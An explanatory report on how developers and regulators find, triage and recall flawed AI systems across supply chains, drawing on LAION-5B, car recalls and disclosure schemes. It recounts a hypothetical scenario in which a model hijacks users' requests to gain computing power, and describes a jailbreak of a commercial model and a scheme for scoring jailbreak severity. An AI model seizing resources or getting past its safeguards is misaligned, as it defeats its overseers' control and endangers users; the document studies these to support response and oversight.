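# Repairing or Recalling Many Deployed AI Systems at Once

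## What it means to recall many AI systems at once

Many AI products share parts. A chatbot, a tool that drafts medical letters and a program that sorts job applications may all run on the same model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. They may also share a dataset, a software library or a safety classifier, which is a smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A flaw in a shared component is present in every product that depends on it, and the organisations responsible may have to restrict, repair or remove all of those products quickly. Makers of cars and medical devices have done this for decades and call it a recall. The practice is new for AI systems and has no settled vocabulary.

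A model usually reaches its users through several organisations. The developer trains it, then releases it or sells access to it. Cloud companies resell that access. Deployers use the model in their own work or products. Other people make derivative models by training it further or compressing it to run on smaller machines.

Suppose a developer trains a model that sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams. Two cloud companies resell access to it, and a software firm uses it in a program that drafts discharge letters for 300 hospitals. The developer also licenses a small version to a manufacturer of bedside tablets and publishes that version for anyone to download. A volunteer compresses the download, and a charity runs the result on laptops in rural clinics. The hospital software, tablets and laptops now all have the same error, and the developer has no contract with most of the people who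 read the doses.

Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make it easy to identify, isolate and correct a failure. For example, if hospitals use a program that a software firm has tuned around one model, they cannot replace that model the way a mechanic replaces a brake pad.

### Patch, rollback, retraining, withdrawal and recall

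Remediation is the general word for any action that removes or reduces a flaw in a deployed system, or makes good the harm it caused. The main kinds of action on the system itself are these:

- A patch is a limited change that corrects the flaw without training a new model from the start. The developer might add a filter that catches implausible doses.
- A rollback puts an earlier version back in place of the current one. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw.
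- Retraining changes the model itself, for instance by training it again on corrected data. It is slow, and it does nothing for derivative models that people have already made from the old version.
- Withdrawal ends further supply. Hospitals that already have the letter program keep it.
- Recall takes back or disables what customers already have.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what staff may have to restore in a rollback besides the old instructions: the configuration, the versions of connected tools, and the format of stored memory. If the system has written to outside databases, staff have to correct those entries separately. Some effects are irreversible, for example when a patient has already acted on a discharge letter.

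"Recall" has a looser meaning in the United States, where it also covers free repairs to vehicles that stay on the road. On 2 December 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator announced a recall of 704,152 Ford SUVs whose exhaust systems may let carbon monoxide into the cabin. According to IBTimes UK's *Two Deaths Potentially Linked to Ford Defect as 704,000 SUVs Recalled*, Ford told owners they could keep driving while it developed a repair. In October 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to be taken off the market until someone can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes" (Marcus 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). That would require both a withdrawal and a recall, a much stricter measure than Ford's repair.

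### The definitions in EU law

European law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its published text of the AI Act's definitions, describes withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recall is any measure that aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers can already use. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under their own name. In the example, the software firm is the provider of the letter program and the hospitals are its deployers. The 2026 amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* marks in the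 text, did not change either definition.

Neither definition requires a physical object. Returning a file achieves little because the sender can keep a copy. In practice, recalling software therefore means taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal is easier to apply to software, because the provider can stop selling licences, remove the program from an app store or delete the download page.

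Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a notice asking clinics to delete a model would seem to count as a recall even if no clinic complied. Both also cover only AI systems, whereas the definitions of placing and making available on the market include general-purpose models as well. The letter program therefore fits the definition of recall better than the model inside it does. The Act does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so it is unclear whether the definition of recall covers a hobbyist's downloaded copy. These points would matter most if an authority used its enforcement powers under the Act to order a recall.

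### How much control the developer keeps

What a developer can do about a flaw depends mostly on where the model runs.

A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network. The developer can change the model for everyone overnight, provided that any cloud company running its own copy cooperates. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same act for a hosted model, because customers have no copy to keep using after the server is shut down. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that apply while a model is running, lists the procedures a platform should have ready: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version with notice, and closing the platform. It found four vendors that offer these in part.

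A developer has partial control over software installed on devices. The maker of the bedside tablets can send an update that repairs the model or switches it off, but the tablet has to be on and connected, and the hospital may want to approve the change first. Withdrawal is easy because the manufacturer only has to stop putting the model on new tablets. Recall proceeds device by device, and the manufacturer may never get confirmation from some of them.

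An open-weight model is one whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no reliable technical way to change or delete their copies, so it can recall the model only by asking people to stop using them. The developer can partly withdraw the model by deleting the download page, but anyone with a copy can post it again.

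Ordinary software offers a close parallel. In October 2026 security researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a free programming language that by some estimates runs about 70% of websites. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that the foundation behind PHP published a patch, and that governments from Washington to Tokyo urged every organisation using the language to install it at once. The foundation could not install the patch for them, and publishing it gave attackers a guide to the flaws, which made every unpatched copy more dangerous.

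### The four stages of a response

An early plan for the hosted case came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted the routine that computer-security teams follow after a break-in. They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but most of the routine would serve for a dosage error too. It has four stages:

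1. Preparation. The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response and writes down who may decide what. It also agrees with customers on a fallback, the system or manual procedure that takes over when another is off, and puts its right to restrict the model into their contracts.
2. Monitoring. Staff gather evidence from repeated tests, checks on inputs and outputs, user complaints and the press. They sort each alert into a real incident, a harmless known event such as a security test, or a false alarm, and pass serious cases upward.
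3. Execution. The developer informs the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, contains it and then repairs the cause. Containment may mean limits on users, on the frequency of access, on capabilities or on permitted uses, or it may mean shutdown.
4. Follow-up. The developer decides whether to restore the service and after what tests, notifies customers and perhaps compensates them, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

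One of the paper's invented scenarios runs through all four. In the middle of the night, a model starts giving irrelevant answers. Under a limit the company set in advance, the system cuts off everyone except a few essential customers once more than 3% of answers draw complaints. Those customers still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. By 5 a.m. the team on duty has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and orders an emergency shutdown without them. Tests later show that the model itself had hijacked the requests to gain computing power. The company then keeps its earlier models off the market as well, until it knows whether they could do the same.

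In real cases, the stages overlap. Ford and its dealers had been collecting reports of cracked exhaust parts since 2020, nearly 7,000 in all, and in July 2026 the company learned of two deaths possibly linked to the defect. It ran new tests from September to November. It planned to start sending notices on 11 December, before a repair was ready, so that owners would watch for symptoms while engineers worked on one. An AI developer may likewise have to warn hospitals about a model's dosing errors before it knows their cause.

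The 2023 paper covers only cases in which the developer or another upstream party controls access, so it leaves out open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on those models "largely unenforceable". They note, however, that most large deployments run on cloud companies' machines, so a cloud company may be able to stop an open model that its developer cannot reach. It could not stop the copies running on the charity's laptops.

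Later work extends the plan beyond the developer. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) asks organisations to check that their response plans cover the whole supply chain and include what they need to communicate with those further down it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks by role. The provider rolls back or retrains the model, while the deployer disables its own application and coordinates with the provider. They also want clear handoffs and named people with the authority to take disruptive steps. They describe current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, which is little progress in the three years since the first plan. *AI Debris* (2026) treats withdrawal as a separate formal stage, in which the organisation makes someone answerable for the risk that remains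 afterwards. It sensibly warns that without legal protection for candid reviews, only organisations with little to hide will adopt the process.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with systems that nobody controls. It proposes containing them by cutting off what they run on (data centres, networks, in the extreme case electricity) and eliminating the threat before lifting those measures. It also covers recovery and resilience, meaning preparations that make such shutdowns less damaging to everyone else. These measures could in principle reach downloaded copies, but they are far out of proportion to a dosage error. For ordinary flaws in open-weight models, the gap that the 2023 paper left seems to remain.

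### What slows the work down

Any mass repair faces four constraints: users depend on the system, few staff are available, procedures handle one case at a time, and records of who is affected are incomplete.

People come to depend more on an AI system the longer it is in use. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to act as more products rely on a model, and they warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list limiting that disruption as an unsolved technical problem. They add that even a repair can cause problems, because researchers need a model to stay the same to reproduce earlier results. During the PHP emergency,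 security agencies told organisations that could not patch immediately to take their systems offline. Some government sites in Europe went offline as a result, and the public lost those services.

Staff shortages were also evident in the same episode, since companies with small security teams are often slow to install patches. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in an AFP interview (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026) that large businesses used to test a patch exhaustively before installing it. He said attackers once needed a month or two to produce a working demonstration of a flaw and about as long again to package it for wider use, but now need hours or days. He advises small organisations to accept the supplier's updates as fast as they can, which saves labour but requires them to trust that the updates break nothing.

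Approval procedures mostly assume one product and one application. O'Brien and colleagues cite AstraZeneca, which paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials and then needed regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to agree before it could continue one of them. Repairing an AI system can raise a similar problem. Under the EU AI Act, a change that the original assessment did not foresee is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition applies to each system separately, so one repair to a shared model may have to be checked against this definition for every product that contains the model. The alternative is a blanket remedy, which treats a whole group the same way without fully examining each case. Ford, for example, is recalling all the SUVs in a group even though it estimates that only about 18% of them have the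 defect.

Ford can do that because it knows which cars it built, and any owner can look up a vehicle by its identification number. An AI developer's records may cover only its direct customers. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying users are fairly easy to identify, but people who use products built on the model are harder to trace. They recommend that developers record who has access to the model, who holds a full copy and where it runs. In the dosage example, the developer could write to the two cloud companies and the tablet manufacturer within the hour. It would need the software firm's help to list the 300 hospitals, and it probably does not know that the charity exists.

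## Finding every affected system

The search often starts with a single complaint, such as a pharmacist telling a software firm that a discharge letter lists a dose a thousand times too high. Someone then has to reproduce the error, find the component that causes it, test related models for the same error, and list every system that uses that component.

### Reproducing the flaw and finding its source

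A model makes some mistakes even when it works as intended, so one wrong answer proves little. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is of little use, because everyone expects the filter to miss some, while a reliable method for getting any email past it is a real finding. They distinguish one-off errors, which fall within a model's expected error rate, from systematic errors, which come from biases in its training data. To find out which kind of error the wrong dose is, the software firm could run a few hundred similar letters through its program and count the errors.

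The firm should also save the exact inputs and outputs, with the date and the model version, because once the developer repairs a hosted model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem.

Staff then need to isolate the faulty component. Besides the model, the letter program contains the firm's own instructions, perhaps a drug database, and a filter. Staff can send the same inputs to the bare model, then add the other parts back one at a time. They may find that one part hides a flaw in another. Cattell and colleagues describe a product in which a language model can produce hate speech but a second model blocks it. The flaw will appear in any other product that uses the same language model without the second one. The list must therefore include every product that contains the faulty component, even those whose outputs look fine.

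The developer then tests its other versions, partly to learn whether an earlier one is safe to go back to. Staff can use a model's ancestry to identify which derivatives to test, but each derivative needs its own tests because further training can weaken a flaw or make it worse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with Meta's own instruction-following version. On tests of resistance to misuse, one derivative scored about 14 points worse than Meta's version and another about 6 points better.

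Models from other developers may have the same flaw because they were trained on the same data or with similar methods. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "universal flaws" for flaws that can affect many general-purpose systems at once. Anyone with access to another developer's model can run the dosage test on it, but only that developer can find out which of its customers are affected.

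### What an inventory has to record

A usable inventory lets a stranger decide whether a system is affected and reach the person who can switch it off. For each system it should record:

- the exact version of the model or, for a downloaded model, the file's hash (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if any part of the file changes)
- the parent model and how someone altered it, for example by further training, compression or merging it with another model
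- any adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that works only on top of a particular base model
- where the model runs, including the cloud endpoint (the network address to which the product sends its requests)
- the product that contains the model, its supplier, and any contractor who operates it
- the owner, meaning someone with authority to disable the system, and a contact who answers at night

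Many organisations would be able to give only the model's name, which is not enough. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a reported flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where, since laws differ from place to place. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

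Version aliases are one reason a name may not identify the model that was used. An alias always points to a developer's current version, so that customers need not edit their code after each update. A hospital program that requests the same alias in March and June may get two different models. If only the June model has the dosage error, staff cannot tell which letters to check from a log that records only the alias. The program has to log the version that answered each request.

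Compressing a model changes its stored numbers, so the volunteer's compressed version of the tablet model has a new hash, and the volunteer may also have renamed it. A search for the original hash finds only exact copies, and a search by name misses any copy that was renamed.

Models inside bought software are even harder to find. The hospitals bought a letter program, and their purchasing records may not mention a model. Software companies handle the equivalent problem with a bill of materials, a list of every component in a product. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes an AI version that should provide verifiable records of a model's supply chain, origin and licence. If the software firm had supplied one with each copy of its program, the hospitals could have searched their records on the day the developer announced the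 flaw.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) tested how fully such lists can be generated automatically for models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. It collected each model's author, licence, base model, datasets and commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files. The researchers left missing entries blank so they could measure the gaps. A list built this way can contain only what the uploader chose to enter.

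### Documentation of derivative models

Uploaders often provide little information about their models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% had a tag for a base model and 7.1% had a tag for a training dataset. Some models have no base model to tag, but almost every model has training data, so most missing dataset tags are omissions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had a model card, the page where the maker describes a model and its uses. The median card was about 240 words long.

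Han and Takahashi looked more closely at the derivatives of four small base models. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 845 further-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, along with 617 adapters, 230 compressed versions and 25 merges. The researchers collected 2,688 further-trained versions and adapters across the four families and used a language model to classify the cards that contained relevant keywords. By its classification, 362 cards named the training dataset and 147 included anything about safety. The keyword filter may have missed a few cards with this information, but the sample also excludes every derivative whose maker did not declare a parent, because the researchers found the models through their base-model tags.

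When the tag is missing, the parent can sometimes be worked out from other information. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with known parents, after the benchmark's makers had removed the tags. A simple program that listed the models mentioned in the text of each card found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. A more complex method, which learned from the network of links between models, ranked the right parent first in about 44%. In a recall, a success rate of 54% would leave nearly half of the untagged derivatives unidentified. The actual share would probably be higher, since makers who omit the tag may also write less in the card.

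Few people check the tags that do exist. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who publish or reuse models verify the base model through its metadata and the uploader's reputation, without technical inspection. A wrong tag can therefore pass from one derivative to the next. *Towards Imputation* argues that methods for reconstructing ancestry have relied too much on what uploaders declare and have ignored the description of a model's structure in its repository. Using that description could help identify the volunteer's compressed copy, whose structure would still resemble the original's under another name.

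### Tracing the LAION-5B dataset

The shortage of dataset records matters most when the flaw lies in the training data. The best-known case is LAION-5B, which many developers used to train image generators. The dataset, made by the non-profit LAION, consists of links to more than five billion images on the public web, each with a caption. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

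404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* cites public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of child abuse images in their data as early as 2021. Developers had flagged some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The systematic search began that September, after someone in the field tipped off David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist. Fortune (2023) reports that another researcher had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the image descriptions.

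Viewing or keeping child sexual abuse images may be a crime, so Thiel could not look through the training data for them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes four other methods. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies of images that child-protection organisations have already catalogued. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a fingerprint that also matches similar images. The other two methods, a search for images close to the known ones and automatic classifiers, produced new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported the matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed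 them where it could.

The search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. It covered about 32 million entries, a small part of the dataset, and the researchers called the validated number "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION later compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million hashes and found 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. LAION presents this as an upper bound that refutes much higher estimates, but the bound applies only to images that child-protection organisations had already catalogued, not to unknown ones.

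Finding out which models were trained on the dataset meant asking their developers or reading what they had published. Stability AI had used parts of LAION-5B for its Stable Diffusion models. Fortune (2023) reports that Google built its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. OpenAI said it did not use LAION. Fortune notes that the connection to LAION was unclear for many other generators.

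LAION took down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, and asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version. LAION (2024) explains that it did this without opening any suspect links because it had computed hashes of all the images in early 2023, as a precaution against people tampering with the data. Holders of old copies can compare them with the new version and delete any entries it lacks. The comparison shows tens of millions of removed entries, most of them harmless, so it does not reveal which ones are illegal.

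Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. The journalist Matt O'Brien (2024), in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset, and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. The dataset had been taken down immediately, eight months before this model, and anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

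### Telling the other developers

LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford report from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Advance notice would have let LAION remove the dataset before the press reported what was in it. The complaint is fair, though LAION's own leaders had known of the risk for two years.

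In computer security, the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and gives it time to make a repair, commonly 90 days, before publishing. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT output passages of its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing.

When several developers' models share a flaw, each developer needs the report. They will not all finish their repairs at the same time, and the first public patch could endanger the models that still lack one, as happened with PHP. In computer security, bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate a case that involves many suppliers. The developers would normally hear first, then the cloud companies and deployers that have to install the repair, and then the public.

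That order makes less sense for the dosage error. Secrecy protects people when an attacker could use the details, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a model confuses two units. Every week of silence exposes more patients to wrong doses. The developer should probably warn the hospitals as soon as it has reproduced the error, even if the technical details follow later.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The person who finds a universal flaw therefore has to report it to each developer separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. If that person stops after the first form, the other developers may never hear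 of the flaw.

### Why vulnerability databases fit AI poorly

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of software flaws, gives each flaw a number. Related standards name the affected products, classify the weakness and score its severity. A hospital can use these to look up a flaw in its database software and find out within minutes whether it runs the affected version.

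The catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. But many serious AI flaws, including the dosage error and most forms of bias, involve no attacker. Cattell and colleagues also note that AI has no agreed scheme for naming products or classifying weaknesses, so a hospital would not know what to look up. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they have. Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw may also depend on what the model is for. A developer that sells a finished chatbot is responsible for its insults in a way that the publisher of a base model meant for further training is not.

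In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems themselves, not the ordinary software around them. When a security company found a weakness in Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and FLARE-AI

Two proposals try to fill this gap. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face worked on both, and they tackle different parts of the problem.

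Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, proposed by Cattell and colleagues in 2024, is mainly a way to decide whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. The developer publishes an extended model card describing the system's purpose and the known problems the developer will not fix. Someone who finds a violation submits the inputs and outputs. The developer checks that these samples support the claim, then that the behaviour falls within the card's scope and violates its stated intent. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data the developer wants to keep confidential. After a report is accepted, the disclosure system stores the samples and reruns them on later versions in case the flaw returns. A developer could use the same samples to test derivatives and older versions, which would save much of the work at the start of a recall.

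The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card. If the card rules out medical use, the dosage error is out of scope, even if many hospitals rely on the model. To address this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause that brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, but they don't specify how many.

FLARE-AI, by contrast, accepts any kind of flaw and focuses on getting the report to the right people. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The software produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter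 names an affected model, adds the relevant developers and security bodies to the list of recipients. The reporter decides whether to send it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which would be an attractive target for attackers.

FLARE-AI is more useful for a flaw that several developers share, because one submission can reach all of them. But each recipient judges the report for itself, so a developer that disagrees can ignore it. The panel in the older proposal would help with this. There is little evidence for either proposal. Cattell and colleagues had a pilot planned when they published. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers report real flaws using early versions of their form and fixed the difficulties the researchers met, but have not yet measured whether the form speeds up repairs.

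Both proposals also send reports only as far as developers. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the subject of flaws that spread through further training, programming interfaces or shared data. A FLARE-AI report about the dosage error could reach the model's developer and its main rivals on the same day, but reaching the 300 hospitals and the charity would still depend on someone having an inventory that lists them.

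### The cost of acting first

A developer that learns of a shared flaw has a commercial reason to keep quiet. In their 2023 plan for correcting hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues warn that a cautious company loses revenue and reputation when it withdraws a model, while less cautious rivals benefit, at least until a serious incident occurs. Customers whose products stop working may switch to a competitor. If the competitor's model has the same undisclosed flaw, a hospital that switches has spent money without making its patients safer. Companies may also doubt that restricting a model will achieve much if open-weight models will soon have the same dangerous capabilities.

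O'Brien and colleagues suggest several remedies, the simplest of which is for the developer to offer customers an earlier model or a refund so that they have less reason to leave. The researchers also want developers to share findings through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. In their scenario of a model that hijacks users' requests, the developer tells its competitors what happened and presses them to keep models of similar size off the internet until better tests exist. The competitors' cooperation would be voluntary, and the researchers leave open whether companies should be required to share such findings.

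Another suggestion is that AI developers form a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do to pool large losses. The club would cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. It would need rules against free riders, such as a company that releases models carelessly and expects the others to pay. Governments could also give companies financial incentives to prepare for withdrawals, or hold companies liable if they fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly.

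Liability looks like the most promising of these, because it puts the cost on the company that waits. It would be hard to enforce against a company that could plausibly claim ignorance of the flaw. A shared reporting system would weaken that excuse, since every developer that received a report would have a dated record of the warning.

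## Deciding which systems to fix first

Once a developer has a list of affected systems, it will probably have more than its engineers can repair at once. Ordering them by urgency and likely benefit is called triage. The developer must decide how serious the flaw is and, separately, in what order staff should handle the systems that contain it. The seriousness of the flaw determines how fast the organisation must act and how senior the people in charge should be. The order also depends on facts about each system, such as how much harm it is doing and how long its repair will take.

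### Scoring a jailbreak

One detailed proposal for rating AI flaws concerns jailbreaks, unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, which led to US export controls and a suspension of the model for all users. Company and government had no common scale for describing how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

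- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs many skilled attempts scores low.
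- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

After restoring access to the model on 1 July, Anthropic published a fuller draft with five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak informational. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores for the four criteria to get a provisional level, then may raise that level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, the lack of any quick repair, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other known ones.

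Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The baseline also explains why people could disagree about the Amazon jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the technique apparently gave researchers information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replies that many less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Both accounts can be true, but Anthropic was assessing a jailbreak of its own product and had an obvious interest in a low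 score, so someone outside the company should be able to repeat the assessment.

Shared flaws make the baseline harder to choose. Suppose one prompt unlocks the same dangerous behaviour in models from five developers. Each developer can argue that its own model adds little to what attackers already have, because the other four models will do the same thing. All five could then give the jailbreak a low score, even though repairing all five models would take the capability away from attackers. The baseline for a shared flaw should probably exclude every model that has the flaw.

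The scale also doesn't account for flaws that cause harm without an attacker. If a model misreads micrograms as milligrams, the error gives criminals nothing useful, so it would score zero for capability gain and be rated informational even if patients were dying from it.

### SSVC, a method without a score

Computer security has an older method that takes harm to the public into account. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, is a decision tree: an analyst answers a few questions in turn, and each combination of answers leads to a decision. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which developed its own version the following year. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, analysts at the agency consider five things:

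- Exploitation: whether anyone is already using the flaw in attacks, or has at least published a way to do so.
- Technical impact: whether an attacker gains partial or total control of the component.
- Automatable: whether an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in.
- Mission prevalence: how far organisations depend on the component for their essential functions.
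- Public well-being: whether the harm to people would be minimal, material or irreversible.

The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means the organisation repairs the flaw in its normal update cycle. "Track*" means the same schedule with closer monitoring. "Attend" means supervisors get involved and the repair happens sooner than normal. "Act" means the organisation's leaders get involved and the repair happens as soon as possible.

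The agency's guide, CISA (2022), combines the answers on mission and well-being into one rating of low, medium or high. If attackers are already using a flaw that gives them total control but that they cannot exploit automatically, the decision is Track when the combined rating is low, Attend when it is medium and Act when it is high. Only four of the tree's 36 paths end in Act, and all four require active exploitation. Analysts may not answer "unknown" and must instead choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. They date their answers on exploitation because the facts change.

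CISA's analysts could have used a numerical score instead. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10 and calls a score of 9.0 or more critical. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* notes that the designers of CVSS expected scores to be accurate to within about half a point. If errors follow a bell curve of that width, a flaw scored 8.9 has about a 60% chance of being "high" and a 40% chance of being critical. An organisation that reserves its emergency team for critical flaws would treat scores of 8.9 and 9.0 differently, even though the gap between them is smaller than the measurement error. CERT/CC also argues that numbers work best when people have good data and agree on how to measure, and that software vulnerabilities meet neither condition. AI flaws hardly meet them either.

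Adding up scores, as Anthropic does, has a related weakness. A powerful jailbreak that takes months to find may get the same total as a weak one that is widely available online, though the two need different responses. Anthropic reduces the problem by stopping the scoring when a jailbreak adds no capability and by letting assessors raise a level. With a decision tree, anyone who objects to a decision can see which answer led to it and dispute that answer.

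SSVC would need some changes before a hospital could use it for the dosage error. The obvious one is to ask whether the flaw has already injured someone instead of whether an attacker has exploited it. The method allows for such changes, since CERT/CC expects organisations that write patches and those that install them to have different priorities and use different trees. But a tree sorts flaws into only a few categories. If 40 affected systems all end up in Act, the analyst still has to choose which one the engineers work on first.

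### How the US regulator ordered the Takata repairs

The car industry faced that choice with airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata. An airbag's inflator burns a propellant to fill the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which degrades over time when exposed to moisture and repeated high temperatures. Automotive Fleet explains that the degraded propellant can burn too quickly and rupture the inflator. In its 2015 order, the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, described six early ruptures outside the existing recalls, all in cars that had spent a long time in the heat and humidity of Florida and Puerto Rico.

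By November 2015 the recalls covered more than 19 million vehicles from 12 manufacturers, and the regulator had confirmed seven deaths in the United States. According to Carrier Management (2015), the regulator then used for the first time its power to force an industry to speed up a recall.

Replacement parts were in short supply because so many cars needed them at once, and the number kept growing. *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* puts the total at 46 million inflators in 29 million vehicles in December 2016, and projects 64 to 69 million inflators in 42 million vehicles by 2020. Some of these cars had already had an inflator replaced with a similar Takata one and needed a second replacement.

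Someone had to decide which cars got the available parts. A fact sheet from NHTSA lists the factors that the regulator used:

- Older inflators were more likely to rupture than newer ones.
- Long exposure to high humidity, as on the Gulf Coast and in Puerto Rico, increased the risk.
- A rupture on the driver's side was more likely to kill than one on the passenger's side.
- Cars with recalled inflators on both sides had a higher risk and were harder to finish repairing.

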